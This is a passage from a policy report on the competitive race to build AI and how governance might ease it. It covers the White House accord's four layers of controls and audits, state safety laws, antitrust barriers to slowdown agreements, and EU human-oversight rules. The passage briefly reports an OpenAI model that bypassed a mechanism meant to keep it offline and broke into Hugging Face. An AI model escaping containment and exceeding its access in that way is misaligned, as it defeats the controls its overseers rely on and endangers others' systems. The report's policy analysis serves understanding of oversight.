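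Governments also compete with each other. If one country taxes AI heavily or requires people to approve important decisions, AI companies may move to another. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the strongest economies could end up in the countries whose people have the least power. A country with a large market could resist by taxing AI services used there, wherever the developer is based, as long as its customers still have money to spend.

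### Whether people would put up with it

Millions of people would probably lose their jobs and be angry about it long before any permanent loss of control. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for treating society as passive. He argues that they describe how problems reinforce each other but not how people might organize and push back. He expects serious conflict between people whose income depends on AI and those who lose from it. Many of the workers under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than people displaced by earlier automation.

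The criticism is fair, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and propose ways to strengthen human influence. They doubt that revolt would succeed against an automated security force. The revolts that Jedlička cites had mixed results. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines from 1811, lost after the government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm laborers who smashed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success. Many were jailed or transported to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale.

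In both revolts, the government needed human soldiers and employers still needed human workers. People resisting AI would have the same advantage if they acted early, but much less of it if they waited until AI ran the factories and the police. A long period of rising wages could lead them to wait.

Jedlička also doubts that every country would go the same way. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's ruling party controls its companies more tightly. A loss of control in one country would not be permanent for humanity if other countries kept control and could help reverse the loss. Kulveit and colleagues have to assume that competition would eventually push those countries in the same direction or leave them too weak to matter. So far, the evidence for competition this strong comes from particular industries, such as trading and software,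 not from whole countries.

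## Rules and agreements meant to relieve the pressure

A careful company has less to fear from its rivals if they have to be careful too. Most of the remedies in the 2023 Overview are based on this idea. By December 2026, governments and companies had adopted weaker versions of several of them, mainly to make developers handle dangerous models more safely rather than to limit how much people depend on AI.

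### What each remedy would change

Hendrycks and colleagues want regulators to hold every developer to a common safety standard, so that careful developers don't fall behind. For example, two months of testing wouldn't put any developer at a disadvantage if all of them had to do it. They want these rules in place before a catastrophe, unlike aviation rules, which people often describe as "written in blood" because so many followed fatal accidents. They also want regulators who don't rely on large companies for their expertise.

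Legal liability would make companies pay for harm that now falls on others. Hendrycks and colleagues list it as a remedy for malicious use, not for the race, but it would also affect the race. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was not careless. A developer with a riskier model would pay more for insurance and have to charge customers more, so neglecting safety would be a less attractive way to compete. Liability should work better for ordinary accidents than for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

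EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to apply a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software, including AI. Victims have to show that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was negligent. But a company can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense might cover the hidden flaws that make advanced AI dangerous.

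Human oversight is the remedy that most directly addresses delegation to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want people to stay involved in important decisions so that someone can double-check any that are irreversible. They add that organizations must coordinate to keep this standard as competition grows, because a firm that pays reviewers is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Even with this standard in place, reviewers might lose the skill to find mistakes.

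International coordination would relieve competitive pressure between countries, as regulation does between companies. A government could impose strict rules with less worry that its AI industry would move to a country with laxer ones. Hendrycks and colleagues think such agreements work best with strong verification and enforcement. The Soviet Union, for example, had joined the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, but the convention provided for no routine inspections, and the Sverdlovsk laboratory that leaked anthrax had kept working on it in secret.

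Their most drastic proposal, which they say may eventually be necessary, is public control of general-purpose AI. Countries could develop advanced AI in a single joint project, as European countries do particle physics at CERN, though no such AI project exists. This would remove commercial rivals from the race to build AI, but a public laboratory could still have an accident, as the state-run plant at Chernobyl did. The same paper also warns that keeping powerful AI in a few hands could help a government entrench its power. And if businesses were allowed to use the project's AI, they would still compete to replace their employees with it.

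In the paper's ideal scenario, developers spend years testing each generation of AI before starting the next. Yet none of the proposed remedies directly limits the speed of development, though a demanding safety standard could slow it. The main agreement that American companies have signed does not directly limit speed either.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy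 frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
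4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Some of its promises require little change, because the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Those practices had not always worked. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. An outside auditor might find such a weakness earlier, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find.

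The people involved already disagree about what the accord is for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves room for later laws, but if politicians treat the accord as a substitute for them, it could delay stronger rules.

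In Gan's model of three racing companies, the accord does not slow the race. An audit does not change how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning, so each company gains as much from speed as before.

Audits could still make AI safer by improving safety work, but the companies would undo part of the benefit. If audits made safety research 50% more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 51%. But because speed would then be less dangerous, the companies would raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 78%. The chance of catastrophe would then fall only to 59%, a loss of about a third of the gain. Even if the four layers became law, each company would still choose its own speed.

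Gan's conclusion depends on the assumption that audits don't affect speed. But an auditor who finds a serious fault can slow a company down, as OpenAI's own discoveries did in 2026. Under the accord, companies should fix the problems they find, but they don't have to stop training until they have. If a board committee had to approve each new training run, the same four layers might slow the race considerably.

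### State laws and the Paris Call

Three states have made some of these safety practices compulsory for the largest developers:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
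| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

A California law lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, though it cited its rivals' likely conduct as the reason.

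The main duties in New York's law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of these companies, so the fine alone is unlikely to outweigh the profit from an early launch. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the provision most likely to make a company delay a release, but the final law dropped it.

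The state laws therefore affect the race mainly by making companies disclose information. A company can check its rivals' frameworks for weakened safeguards, and state officials learn about accidents that companies might have kept quiet. Illinois goes furthest with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The accord's third layer only recommends such audits. The Illinois requirement doesn't start until 2028, however, and AI companies may release many more models before then.

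International agreements are even weaker. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still be useful, because a warning about a dangerous flaw helps whoever receives it, even if some rivals send none. But if a company that signed delayed a model for safety, it would still have to compete with Google and Meta.

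*AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes the launch of Team Human, a public campaign that demands an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This demand is closer to what the 2023 Overview proposed.

### When slowing down looks like collusion

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two phone makers agreed to delay their next models by a year, customers would be left with older phones, and a court would probably call the agreement collusion. An agreement between AI companies to train models more slowly looks much the same, even if its purpose is safety. The US Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in 1978, when an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work.

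On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI business. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed, and executives can share an opinion without making an agreement. But even a weak suit may discourage companies from discussing a slowdown, because plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

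Amodei had already asked the US government for an antitrust waiver. The Associated Press described this as a narrow request for safety talks, and reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for it. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, described the request as permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace. That is a much larger request, because two companies can compare methods for testing a model without agreeing when to release it.

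The government's first public reaction was hostile. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view from the administration. A moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes its own way to structure safety talks.

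Suspicion of agreements to slow down is reasonable, because they could protect today's leaders from newer competitors. The German carmakers who coordinated on emissions equipment used their cooperation to pollute more. But an agreement can protect its members' profits and also reduce a real danger. The carmakers' case supports government supervision of safety talks more than a ban on them.

Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their joint safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for this work than the debate suggests. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Firms can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would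 challenge a plan. These options suit shared safety research better than an agreement to train models more slowly.

The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but adds that the model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

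An antitrust waiver would let companies agree to limit their pace, but each could still gain by breaking the agreement, so it would also need monitoring and penalties. A law that limited every company's pace could provide both. It would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies can legally lobby together for a law, and obeying a legal limit isn't collusion.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would fund itself. A neutral body would help AI companies share computing power, data and discoveries. It would charge them for the danger they added by speeding up AI, and spend the money on research into keeping AI under control. Companies would join if cooperation was worth more to them than the fee. The scheme needs safety research that doesn't also make AI more capable, and Kapelko shows that without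 such research, arranging more deals doesn't solve the problem. The scheme is also risky because it would speed up the race at first.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A safety rule can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. The developer decides how much safety to build in, then the second company decides how much to add. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

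In a simple version of the model, revenue equals the final safety level and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the results are:

| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Safety the second company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Second company must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
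| Developer must reach 0.50 and second company 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. A rule that requires the second company to reach 0.40 makes the product a fifth less safe, because the developer stops spending on safety once it knows that the second company must reach 0.40 whatever happens. The second company then has to do all the safety work, and it does no more than the law requires. The developer earns slightly more.

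In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has the same effect. A lower minimum doesn't, because the developer would lose too much revenue from the less safe product. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies in the simple model get some of the revenue, there is a weak rule that lowers safety if it applies only to the second company.

With well-chosen rules for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. They could not reach this result through promises alone, because once the developer has spent more on safety, the second company gains by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation. A less charitable explanation is that they want rules that keep out competitors, and both could be true of the same company.

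The result is a warning against regulating only the hospitals and banks that use AI, and not its developers. It counts less against the state laws, which apply to developers. The model also has only one developer, so it cannot show how a weak rule would affect a race. And it assumes that a safer product earns more, which may not be true when the people at risk never bought the product.

### Large firms and foreign competitors

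Rules can protect large companies even if nobody designed them to. If audits and lawyers cost each developer $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on them, while a company with $50 billion would spend only 0.01%. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote that regulation should reward higher safety standards, not greater resources or better lawyers.

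New York exempts smaller companies based on their revenue, but revenue is an imperfect measure of danger. A new company with billions from investors and no customers could train a very capable model. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would cover that company, but it might also burden a small firm whose model is harmless.

Driving out smaller rivals might reduce the danger, since risk rises with the number of competitors in Gan's model. But the surviving companies would face less pressure to keep prices low and have more influence over the officials who regulate them. A common limit on speed reduces risk much more in the same model, so a regulator would be unwise to pursue safety by driving out competitors.

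Foreign competitors are a harder problem for any national rule. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the American lead shrinks, and in Armstrong's model a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. A country can apply its rules to every product sold there, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does with AI. Such rules cover a Chinese chatbot sold in Paris, but not a dangerous model that a company trains in China for its own use.

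A treaty can put countries that don't join at a disadvantage. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and eventually every country joined. AI would be harder to control this way because a company can copy software across a border in minutes. The advanced chips needed to train the largest models are easier to track, but an AI treaty would still need the cooperation of the few countries that make them.

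### Rules that keep people involved in decisions

A company could follow the White House accord and all three state laws and still let AI make every business decision, because these measures cover dangerous models and accidents, not how much work people hand over to AI. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help run critical infrastructure.

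The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it. The organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

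These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. Firms therefore have another year or more to build their procedures around AI before the law requires them to keep people in a position to intervene.

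The duty would relieve some competitive pressure, because a bank's EU rivals could not legally skip the expense of oversight to win its customers. But it doesn't cover most of the work that firms now delegate to AI. For example, an online shop can let AI decide every refund, and a software company can let AI write and check its own code. The Act also largely exempts research on AI systems before they reach the market, so it does little to limit AI developers from handing their research to AI.

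Older and narrower laws also limit what companies can delegate to AI. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that an automated credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. In California, a health insurer can't refuse treatment as medically unnecessary unless a licensed health professional makes the decision. Because that law covers the state's whole market, an insurer can't undercut its rivals by leaving those refusals to AI.

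A legal duty to involve a person in a decision doesn't guarantee that the person checks anything. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they refused after a computer flagged them. Cigna disputed the report. A stronger law could require firms to test their reviewers with planted mistakes and to improve the process when the reviewers catch too few.

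Dependence itself gets even less attention. The nearest thing to a rule against it is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. They must plan how they would leave a supplier of critical computing services without disrupting their business. This could make it easier to switch off a faulty AI system. But a bank could comply by arranging to use a second AI supplier, even if none of its employees knew how to assess a loan anymore.
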